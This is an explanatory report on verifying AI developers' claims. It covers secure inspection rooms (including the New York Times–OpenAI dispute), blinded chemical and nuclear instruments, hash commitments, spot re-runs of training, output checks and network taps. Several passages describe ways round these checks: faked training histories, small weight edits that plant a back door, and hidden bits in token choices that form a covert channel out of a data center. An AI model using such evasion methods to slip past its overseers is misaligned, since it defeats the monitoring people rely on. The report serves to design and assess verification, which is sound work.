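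OpenAI replied in the same letter that badly written searches had overloaded the system, and that the disruptions ended once the visitors managed the system's resources better. OpenAI had prepared several hundred terabytes of text and installed hundreds of tools, but it said the visitors had also asked for irrelevant tools, such as software for maps and audio. Both accounts could be true, since nobody had much experience with searches like these. The newspapers wanted OpenAI to state which of their works it had used, but OpenAI calculated that their latest demands, covering nearly 20 million works, amounted to almost 500 million separate requests.

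### The erased searches

OpenAI had given the newspapers two virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one) for searching its training data. By late November, the newspapers' team had spent more than 150 hours that month searching, according to Austin (2024). On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure and file names, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*, a TechCrunch article. Without these, the newspapers could not use the recovered results to show where OpenAI had used their articles.

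MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reports that the newspapers' lawyers wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blames a change to the machine's setup that the newspapers had requested, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the newspapers should not have stored their results, and that they only had to run the searches again.

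On either account, the company under inspection could accidentally erase the inspectors' work, and the rules did not let the inspectors take a full copy with them. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by keeping a second copy of its results in the room, on a drive that neither side can change alone.

### Later orders, to December 2026

After the erasure, the two sides spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. News Plaintiffs (2026) say OpenAI handed over the results nine months after telling the judge it had no efficient way to search the data.

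In January 2025 the California court went beyond inspection and ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete training dataset for GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The two sides had to file new security rules under seal. A judge may therefore order further disclosure if a secure room does not give the other side enough.

The New York dispute then moved to ChatGPT's conversations with users, which could show whether the model repeated newspaper articles. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the conversation logs it would otherwise delete, even those that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). In October, the newspapers and OpenAI agreed to end this continuing duty (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

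Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with personal details removed. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy, but a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had already supplied the conversations in December 2025, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. According to the newspapers, Wang called the result "unusable". In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

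On 9 July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it had been searching its training data and logs for their articles since before the first newspaper sued, while telling the court for two years that it could not. They rely mainly on an OpenAI employee's testimony from April, much of which is blacked out in the public version. OpenAI replied that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). By early December the court did not appear to have ruled on the request. In November the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

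If the newspapers are right, they spent months in the room on searches that OpenAI could have run for them. An AI inspector should therefore ask a developer early what search tools it has and what analyses it has done, and there should be a penalty for false answers. The inspector would still need to run some searches independently, because a developer could leave out unfavorable results.

### What a room could do for AI inspections

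A secure room suits anything people can read, including training code, safety documents and incident reports. An inspector might learn from the code how the developer filters its data or what behaviour it rewards during training.

Reading model weights is pointless, because none of the numbers means anything on its own. Training data is readable, but there is far too much of it. At six bytes a word, 300 terabytes of text is about 50 trillion words, which would take one person some 380,000 years to read without a break. The inspector therefore needs software to search the data and to run the model or study its internal activity. A laptop in the room is enough only if it connects to much more powerful computers, as OpenAI's did.

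The room then needs a rule on which results an inspector may take out. The New York order, which allows counts but not copied text, is a good starting point. An AI inspector might leave with the number of matches to a list of banned biological sequences, a test score, and a hash of the weights. But an inspector who writes the search software could hide stolen data in these results. A ten-digit score can carry about 33 bits, so smuggling out a two-terabyte weight file would take roughly 480 billion scores. A strict limit on the amount of output therefore protects the weights well, even from a dishonest inspector.

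A secure room does not protect a training method that fits into one sentence, because the inspector can remember it. To protect such secrets, the developer has to rely on vetting inspectors, a legal duty of secrecy and perhaps a ban on working for competitors, all of which are weaker against a foreign government's inspector.

The developer's control of the computers is also a problem for the inspector. OpenAI ran the machines that the newspapers used, which raises the same concern as bank software that records what examiners open. Huawei's centre was better because its vetted staff did the analysis in their own building, although they depended on Huawei for funding and equipment. Neutral data centres could reduce the problem for AI models.

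Inspectors in a secure room also see only what the owner puts there. Artists suing Google were still arguing in October 2025 about which datasets it had to produce, according to Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* (2025). Even a dataset that looks complete may not be the one used to train the model. The Huawei centre could test the equivalent claim about software by rebuilding it, but repeating the training of a leading AI model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if the developer was honest, the result might not match exactly, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Rerunning small parts of the training would be more practical, provided the developer could not change its records after learning which parts the inspector had chosen.

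## Instruments that report only whether a sample or weapon matches

Inspectors in a secure room can read the owner's secrets, even if they are allowed to take away only a few numbers. Some instruments hide the secrets from the inspectors too. They take a full measurement, compare it with a list or limit that both sides have agreed on, and display only the result of the comparison. Chemical weapons inspectors have regularly taken such an instrument into commercial plants since 2006. Physicists have been trying to build one for nuclear warheads since the late 1980s, but no treaty has used one.

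### How the instrument identifies a chemical

OPCW inspectors use gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, which can detect a substance at one to ten parts per million. Suppose they want to check a drain at Tarnside, the invented ink company that makes thiodiglycol and is keeping an unreleased pigment secret.

1. A Tarnside employee takes the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors divide it into eight portions. They analyze two on site, give one to Tarnside's government and keep the rest in reserve in case of a dispute.
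2. The instrument heats a little of the sample until it turns into vapour, and helium carries the vapour through a long, thin tube. Some substances cling to the tube's lining more than others, so they come out at different times.
3. As each substance comes out, electrons break its molecules into charged fragments. The instrument records the masses of the fragments, which form a characteristic pattern.
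4. Software compares the times and patterns with the OPCW's database of chemicals that matter to the treaty.

In open mode, the inspectors see data on everything that came out of the tube, from which a good chemist could learn a lot about the pigment. In blinded mode, they see only matches with the database. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, explains that the software counts a chemical as identified if its match score exceeds 80 percent. At Tarnside, the screen would show thiodiglycol, which the company has declared, and nothing about the pigment.

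The instrument still records everything in blinded mode, so Tarnside has to trust the software and watch the computer. Some governments objected that the hard disc also held two commercial libraries, which inspectors could have used to identify unrelated chemicals. The OPCW removed the libraries, and inspectors may install them only if the host agrees.

### The trial of 2006 to 2008

The OPCW tried out routine sampling at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals between September 2006 and March 2008. According to the OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-up Period* (2008), inspectors carried out 13 of these inspections in 13 countries, including China, India and the United States. They found no undeclared scheduled chemicals. Each inspection cost about €15,000 more than usual, because two chemists and the equipment had to travel with the normal team of three.

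This is weak evidence that sampling would detect cheating. Inspectors generally took one to three samples per visit, only from declared plants, and the hosts had five days' notice. The trial mainly showed that the equipment worked in the field and that companies could accept its use.

Hosts could have had the protection of blinded mode in all 13 inspections, but used it in only two. The OPCW concluded that most of the governments no longer expected open mode to expose business secrets. Many had sent officials to its laboratory beforehand to watch the instrument being used. They also accepted the OPCW's argument that open mode makes it easier to clear up an ambiguous result, because inspectors can look up a substance in general chemical libraries.

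Ambiguous results are mostly a problem for honest companies. Suppose an ingredient of Tarnside's pigment resembles a nerve agent ingredient closely enough to score 83 percent. The blinded screen shows the name of the nerve agent ingredient, and the inspectors can't check the rest of the data to find the mistake. Tarnside can switch to open mode and reveal something about its pigment, agree to send part of the sample to outside laboratories (only American ones if the sample is American), or remain under suspicion.

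By February 2016 the OPCW had carried out 82 inspections with sampling at Schedule 2 plants. The OPCW's *Progress Report on the Use of Sampling and Analysis* (2016) notes that inspectors routinely reported matches with scheduled chemicals that the plant had not declared. Some matches were false, which inspectors could tell by analyzing the rest of the data. Others were real but came from harmless by-products, in amounts too small to declare. Even mustard gas can form as a trace impurity in ordinary production, according to the OPCW's scientific advisers. The standard analysis shows which chemicals are present but not how much of each, so a blinded result alone can't distinguish a trace from a large quantity.

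Inspectors can also get a false all-clear. At one plant in the trial, the database lacked data on three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals that the company had declared. A blinded instrument would have shown nothing for those three, as if they were absent. Inspectors could notice the gap because they knew what the plant made, but if the product had been secret, they would have had no reason to look. The database had grown to 4,022 chemicals by 2016, but it can never be complete because some entries in the treaty's schedules cover families of chemicals with an unlimited number of members.

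A search of an AI developer's training data for banned biological sequences would have the same weaknesses if it reported only matches. It might miss a slightly altered sequence or raise a false alarm over a harmless related one. The chemical trial suggests that an agreement should let developers start in blinded mode but specify in advance what they must show if the two sides dispute a match. Some developers might then choose open mode, as most of the chemical plants' governments did, although developers whose data include private conversations would have a better reason to refuse.

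### The Trilateral Initiative

Nuclear weapons inspectors face a similar problem, though the secrets in a warhead belong to a state rather than a company. Plutonium can be identified by its radiation, but a full measurement could also reveal how the weapon works. This is one reason treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles and bombers and counted warheads only indirectly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries build nuclear weapons, so they can't simply show a warhead to international inspectors.

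From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to let the agency check plutonium from dismantled weapons. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference summary, counts 98 joint events. The partners considered every possible measurement method, according to Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*. They chose ordinary radiation detectors behind an information barrier, which is hardware and software between a detector and an inspector that let through only a pass or fail result. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe an instrument that would check whether

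- a container holds plutonium;
- the plutonium is of the kind used in weapons, with less than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239; and
- there is more of it than an agreed minimum.

One detector measures the energies of the gamma rays, which differ between the two isotopes and so give the ratio between them. Another counts neutrons that arrive in bursts. These come mainly from plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split on their own, so the count gives the weight of that isotope. With m for the weight of plutonium-240 and r for the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239,

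total plutonium ≈ m × (1 + 1/r).

Suppose the detectors measure 120 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06. The container then holds about 2,120 grams of plutonium. If the agreed minimum is 2,000 grams, the inspector sees three passes but learns neither the exact weight nor the exact ratio.

The design keeps secret data only in temporary memory, and the computers have no hard drives. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power and the data disappear. The instrument also has an open mode for unclassified samples, which lets inspectors see the raw data and check that the instrument works.

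In the summer of 2000 American scientists demonstrated a version of this system to a Russian delegation. They measured two unclassified plutonium samples in open mode and then a real weapon component in secure mode. They then measured one of the unclassified samples, chosen by the Russians, in secure mode to show that the result was the same as in open mode. The matching result was reassuring, but a rigged instrument could have measured the samples correctly and still given a false result for the weapon component. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed emissions tests using software that detected the test. Langner and colleagues' design reduces this danger by giving the measuring electronics no signal about which mode the system is in, but a hidden program might still distinguish a weapon from a test sample by its radiation.

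Secrecy also made faults hard to find. Two prototypes had intermittent problems that occurred only in secure mode, when the engineers could not see diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggest showing error codes to the host alone, through a one-way connection, so that the inspector need not fear tampering. Inspectors also could not test the instrument on plutonium they knew to be typical of the weapons, because that plutonium's properties were secret too.

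*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the end of the initiative mainly to a loss of political momentum. The partners had also not settled how inspectors could establish that the equipment was genuine. Scientists kept working on the instrument and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

### The British-Norwegian box

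In 2007 Britain and Norway began to design an information barrier, the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without them had worked together on this kind of verification. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes their box, which connects a gamma-ray detector to a small battery-powered computer. A green light means a sealed container holds the declared material, and a red light means it holds none or too little. The box then deletes its data.

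The two countries tested the box in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear power dismantling an invented bomb called Odin. British inspectors followed the bomb's core from one sealed container to the next. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium so that nobody could learn a real secret. Both prototypes worked, but the host had supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and the inspectors did not check it for tampering.

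The designers planned for such checks. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to replace any part of the box with a spare, and take the original away to examine. After the measurement, they can examine everything except the part that processed the data, which is the part a cheat would most want to alter.

By 2012 the box could measure real plutonium, and the project tested it at a nuclear site in Dounreay, Scotland. It now checked whether the plutonium contained enough plutonium-239 to count as weapons-grade. The engineers wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in code much closer to machine instructions, to find out which was easier to check.

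In an exercise in December 2010, the host would not explain how it built the containers and said little about the room where the measurement would take place. The Norwegian inspectors therefore could not rule out that the host might use the containers or the room to fool the detector, and they failed to work out a suitable inspection plan. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two governments, calls the box a research tool and says that it would be challenging to use in practice.

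### Equipment that both sides can trust

The host must be sure that the box leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the result is true. If the inspector brings the box, the host may fear a hidden memory or transmitter, and if the host brings it, the inspector may fear a hidden switch that turns the light green. The inspector could check for a switch by taking the box apart after the measurement, but by then the box may contain the secret, so the host will not hand it over. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) found that about thirty years of research had not produced a system that satisfied both sides.

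Designing the instrument jointly helps because both sides then know what it is supposed to contain, but it doesn't show that the instrument actually used follows the design.

Random choice among identical boxes addresses that problem. In a version that Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, describe, the inspectors supply n copies of the instrument. The host takes apart all but two of them, and both sides use the remaining two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at

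2 / [n × (n − 1)],

which is one in 45 for ten copies. This is the chance that two rigged copies both survive. A single rigged copy among ten has a one in five chance of surviving, and one may be enough to leak a secret. The host also has to recognize a rigged copy when taking it apart. The circuits on many modern chips are too small for X-ray images to show, so destroying more copies may not help.

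Kütt and Glaser therefore built their box around an Apple IIe, an early-1980s home computer. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current one, and hobbyists have mapped the whole circuit. The processor dates from the 1970s, so its designers could hardly have built in a way to cheat in a warhead inspection. Glaser blamed the failure of earlier proposals, including the British-Norwegian one, on complexity. "Someone will add a bell and a whistle here or there," he said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), until nobody fully understands the device.

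The Apple box compares each warhead with a trusted one, such as a warhead that inspectors have picked at random from a deployed missile. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Tᵢ is the number of gamma rays in range i from the trusted warhead and Mᵢ the number from the warhead under inspection. If the trusted warhead gives 1,000 in one range and the other gives 1,030, that range adds 0.9 to the total. If the other gives 1,200, it adds 40. A warhead passes if the total stays below an agreed limit. In tests with small radioactive sources, the box clearly distinguished cobalt from cobalt with a little caesium added, in 150 measurements of each. A real inspection would take two to three minutes per warhead.

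This solution has weak points too. The two sides have to store the secret measurement of the trusted warhead somewhere. They also have to check the program, and a cheat might disguise a new chip as an old one.

Kowitt and colleagues built a circuit with no processor or software. It consists of about 500 common electronic parts, large enough for inspectors to X-ray or test one by one. It counts only the neutrons that pass through the object and arrive in two short periods after each pulse from the source. Uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in one period and few of those that would arrive in the other. The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium substituted for it, a difference of six standard deviations. A uranium foil of secret thickness hides further details, using a technique related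 to zero-knowledge proofs.

Raw detector signals pass through only 15 of the 500 parts, so the host knows where to look for a leak. But the test objects were simple plates, and the team did not test whether a fake of a different shape would pass. Someone could also tamper with the detector, cables or power supply, a risk the team left for later work.

Another idea is for each side to supply part of the box. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the host provides the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector provides the program that runs on it. Each side reads the result on its own unit. This makes it hard for the inspector to hide a transmitter in the hardware, or for the host to hide a false result in the program. A rigged processor could still change what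 the program does, so the inspector would need to examine the host's chips.

None of these devices has gone beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an arms control agreement. A United Nations expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament should start work in 2027, according to Mayhew and colleagues.

Inspectors of AI models could not rely on such simple electronics. The 6502 runs at about a million steps a second, so even at one byte per step it would take 23 days to read a two-terabyte file of model weights. But files are easier to check than warheads in one respect, because every computer that works correctly calculates the same hash from the same file. Each side could bring its own computer to a sealed room, feed in the same weights and compare the hashes, which would differ if one computer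 gave a false result. A rigged computer could still store a copy of the weights, so the inspector's computer would have to stay in the room afterwards.

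## Committing to training records in advance and re-running samples of them

Matching hashes can show that two files of model weights are identical, but not how the developer made the model. An inspector needs the training records for that, and the developer has time to rewrite them before an inspection. Cryptography offers an easy way to rule out later changes. Establishing that the records were true to begin with is harder. The main proposal is to re-run small parts of the training and check whether the results match the records.

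### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long, which changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the file. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its training data in March and shows an inspector the data in September. The inspector hashes the data, and if the result matches the published hash, the developer has not changed the data since March. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

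A commitment has to be binding, meaning the developer cannot find a different file with the same hash and present that one instead. It also has to be hiding, meaning the inspector cannot work out the file from the hash.

A hash alone does not hide a value that can be guessed. If a form contains only the number of chips in a building, an inspector can hash every number up to a million within seconds and see which one matches. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the form before hashing it, and reveals that number only when it opens the commitment. The scheme in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) also includes a random number from the inspectors, so they know the commitment was made after they supplied that number.

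Binding holds only as long as nobody breaks the hash function. Finding two files with the same 256-bit hash by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any computer. But researchers sometimes find shortcuts, and in 2017 they produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. Rival governments may also suspect hidden weaknesses in each other's standards. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) therefore combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so a cheater would have to break both.

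### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets a developer prove something about one document without handing over the whole dataset, as it would have to if it had used a single hash for all the data. With four documents, A to D, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the results for A and B together and the results for C and D together. It then hashes these two values together and publishes the result, called the root.

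To prove later that C was in the dataset, the developer supplies C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The inspector recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. The contents of A, B and D stay secret.

Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to the proof. With 2³⁰ documents, or about a billion, the inspector needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, 960 bytes in total, to check any document against the root.

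This proves that a document is in the dataset, but an inspector looking for banned data wants proof that it isn't. The developer could sort the documents by their hashes and open the two neighbours that the banned document would fall between. The inspector would still have to check that the sorting was correct. The method also detects only exact copies, because adding one comma to a banned text changes its hash and its place in the tree.

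### Nuclear declarations in escrow

Arms control researchers have proposed commitments for a similar problem. A government that declares all its nuclear sites gives its rival a list of targets, and may regret doing so if the talks fail. In 2005 a report from the US National Academies suggested that governments could exchange hashed declarations and reveal the contents gradually.

Philippe and colleagues worked out a version for North Korea. They lay a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over the country. For each point, North Korea would commit in a Merkle tree to either a description of the site there or a statement that there is none. It would publish only the tree's root, which fits on a slip of paper.

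As the talks progressed, North Korea would open one site at a time and let inspectors compare the description with what they found. An entry can have layers, so North Korea might first reveal the type of facility and only later, before a visit, the number of warheads. Outsiders expected 100 to 200 sites, so almost all the entries would be empty, but the Americans could not tell which ones.

Because every location has a fixed place in the tree, the Americans could also test whether the declaration was complete. If they suspected a site, they would name its coordinates and North Korea would have to open that entry. If the entry listed the site, the inspectors could wait until its turn came. If it didn't, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection.

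Talks with North Korea broke down in 2019, and no government appears to have used such an escrow. The design is still useful for AI, because a developer could also commit to everything at the start and reveal a run's total computation long before any of its code. But a commitment only stops the developer from changing its declaration later, and the declaration could be false from the start. Inspectors in North Korea would have found a false declaration by visiting the site, and inspectors of AI developers need some equivalent of that visit.

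### Re-running parts of a training run

The equivalent is recomputation, which means rerunning a sampled piece of a recorded computation to check whether it gives the recorded result. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that a verifier choose afterwards which pieces of the training to check. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, turned the idea into a plan for enforcing rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, developers would keep records that explained these snapshots, and governments would track who owned the chips.

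Later designs differ in detail, but a typical check goes like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, code, settings and starting weights.
2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and whatever else it would need to resume from there. It puts the hashes of the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. The verifier then picks some segments (stretches of training between two checkpoints) at random.
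4. For each one, the developer opens the starting checkpoint, the data used and the weights at the end.
5. Someone loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the weights the developer committed to.

The order matters, because a developer that knew the choice in advance would only need to do those segments honestly. In *SciCheck* (2026) the choice depends on a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain. The verifier then measures

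error = distance between the re-run's final weights and the committed ones / distance the weights moved during the segment.

If the weights moved by 50 units and the re-run ends 0.5 units away from the committed result, the error is 1 percent. The two sides have to agree beforehand how much error they will accept.

A dishonest developer might train a model on banned data, then construct a harmless training history that leads to the same weights. The crudest way is to declare the finished weights as the starting weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, block this by hashing all the training documents and using the result to seed a random number generator, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes both, so the developer cannot adjust the data until they lead to the weights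 it already has.

What happens if the re-run and the record disagree? *Verde* (2025) has a method for two parties that trained the same model and got different results. Suppose the training took a million steps and each side saved 100 checkpoints. A referee finds the first checkpoint at which their hashes differ. Both sides repeat only the 10,000 steps before it, again saving 100 checkpoints, and then do the same with the 100 steps in dispute. That leaves a single step for the referee to examine. With N checkpoints per round, each side repeats at most

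1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the training, or about 1 percent for N = 100.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a share f of the segments is false. A randomly chosen segment is then honest with probability 1 − f, and k of them are all honest with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. If a re-run always exposes a false segment, the chance of catching the cheat is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, calculates what this means in practice:

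| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of segments, so a verifier needs no more checks for a huge run than for a moderately large one. If the run has 30,000 segments of equal length, re-running 300 of them takes 1 percent of the original computation.

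But the developer has to store the checkpoints. A model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 checkpoints fill 81 terabytes. Storing them costs little compared with the training, but they divide the run into only about 100 segments, and a verifier would have to re-run 95 of those to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single false one. For 30,000 segments, the developer would need about 24,000 terabytes. A faithful re-run also requires the optimizer state (the running averages that training software uses to decide the next adjustment), and saving that too would take several times as much storage.

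Developers can store fewer checkpoints. *SciCheck* lets the verifier choose checkpoints after each pass through the data, and the developer then deletes the rest. Developers of large language models often go through most of their data only about once, so the verifier would need to choose more often. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that saves only some checkpoints and recomputes the others when the verifier asks for them. The recomputed checkpoints must be bit-for-bit identical to the originals for the hashes to match.

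Sampling is weakest against a cheat who needs to falsify only a few segments. If three segments out of 30,000 contain banned data, 300 random checks have a 3 percent chance of finding any of them. This is a serious limitation for a rule against dangerous biological data, because the banned files might be a tiny part of the training set.

### Tests on GPT-2

Choi and colleagues looked for ways to spot suspicious segments of training without re-running all of it. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and simulated several kinds of cheating.

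One of their tests relies on a model being unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer says it used certain documents just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict those documents unusually well. Invented checkpoints did not show this effect, even when the verifier tested only 1 percent of the data. The researchers estimate that the new tests would require about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training.

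The memory test cannot reveal secretly added documents, because the verifier doesn't know which ones to test. Adding data did make the weights move further than usual during that segment, and re-running the segment confirmed the cheating. This worked when the extra data was only 5 percent of a segment and came from a different source. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and would also miss small direct changes to the weights, which someone could use to plant a back door.

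Their protection against invented histories also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The attempts do not exist before training starts, so the developer cannot hash them in advance. This gap has become more important since 2023, because developers now use reinforcement learning extensively to train their leading models. Developers could still commit to the attempts during training, and a verifier could re-run samples of them, but the verifier would find it harder to rule out that a developer had picked the data to reach a particular result.

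### Why a re-run gives slightly different numbers

Even when a developer's training records are accurate, a re-run may not match them, because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. On an AI chip, the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

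*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large language model answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. The software always picked the most likely next word, which should have made every answer the same.

DiFR checks the output of a finished model despite this noise. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds some random noise before it picks the highest one. If the company running the model discloses the seed of its random number generator, a verifier can add the same noise. The verifier then calculates

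gap = score of the verifier's preferred token − score of the company's token.

The gap is zero if both picked the same token, which happened more than 98 percent of the time. Rounding can change the choice between tokens that score 8.31 and 8.30, but it is unlikely to explain the choice of a token that scores 5. A large average gap therefore suggests a different model or different settings.

From 300 tokens of output, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish the full model from a version compressed to four bits per weight. When they also had a short fingerprint of the model's internal activity, they needed only two tokens. The check takes less computing time than producing the text, because the verifier can process the whole answer at once instead of token by token. The check was less reliable for subtle changes. With one model, a slight increase in the randomness setting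 was hard to tell from the ordinary differences between two types of Nvidia chip.

This is good enough for a customer who wants to know whether a supplier has substituted a cheaper model, but a hostile government could exploit the remaining 2 percent. If two tokens are equally defensible in one position out of 50, the choice between them can carry one hidden bit, and over many answers these bits add up to a secret channel out of the data center.

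Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that verifiers need not accept any noise. In tests with common software on Nvidia chips, results repeated exactly when the chip type, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Some older routines for compressed models did not repeat exactly, because they add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of these conditions, only batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per calculation.

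Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts, bit for bit, a small model's calculations on several types of Nvidia chip. A verifier might therefore not need the same chips as the developer. The program is slow, but speed matters less if the verifier only checks samples.

These results are more encouraging than earlier work, which either tolerated some noise or forced chips to add numbers in a fixed order. An early version of the fixed-order approach slowed the chips by about 20 percent, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek now reports very little loss of speed. But Cankaya tested finished models and did not repeat any training. Rounding also cannot always reveal a secret extra request in a batch. For prompts above about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected how the model processed the prompt, so an extra request would have left no trace at that stage.

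### Network taps

Even an exact re-run cannot show that the recorded training took place on the chips the inspector is worried about. A developer could carry out a small, harmless training run, commit to every step of it honestly, and use most of its data center for something else. The inspector therefore also needs observations of the data center from a source the developer does not control.

Network taps could do this. A tap copies the traffic on a cable, and in Cankaya's system overview it sends the inspector only hashes of what it sees. Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question:

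1. The question enters a group of chips through a fiber-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A splitter, which is little more than two glass fibers fused together, copies the light to the tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic without interpreting it. The developer and the inspector both receive the hashes, and the developer recalculates them to make sure that the tap is not sending out anything else.
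3. The developer keeps the traffic itself.
4. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching traffic into a small set of sealed computers in its own building.
5. These computers run the model again and check that it gives the recorded answer. The inspector learns the result only if they all agree.

The two sides would use at least three such computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. A rigged computer could still leak a bit of information each time it deliberately disagreed with the others, so the two sides would need to limit how many faults they tolerate. They would also have to decide in advance how to handle a mismatch, which might come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Chemical weapons inspectors face a similar problem when their instrument gives a false positive for a banned substance.

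Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent as much as the data center. These taps work well for monitoring finished models, because questions and answers contain little data. Training is harder to observe because the chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data inside the cluster. The inspector would have to tap the much faster connections between chips or treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit.

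A developer might also try to bypass the taps, for example by sending signals through the power lines. Cankaya's system overview proposes keeping such hidden channels below about a thousand bits per second, since blocking them completely would be much harder.

A secret model could also sit in a machine's spare memory. To check for this, an inspector can fill the memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen parts of it. A machine that returns them all quickly has no room left for a secret model. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 43 minutes for one unit of Nvidia's GB200 system, or about 24 hours with its disks included. An inspector could therefore do it occasionally but not every day.

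### Pilots

No one has yet shown that the whole system works against a determined cheat. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with older H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team has the final say on the technical test plan and publishes the results even if they are bad, so the site provides better evidence than a developer's own demonstration.

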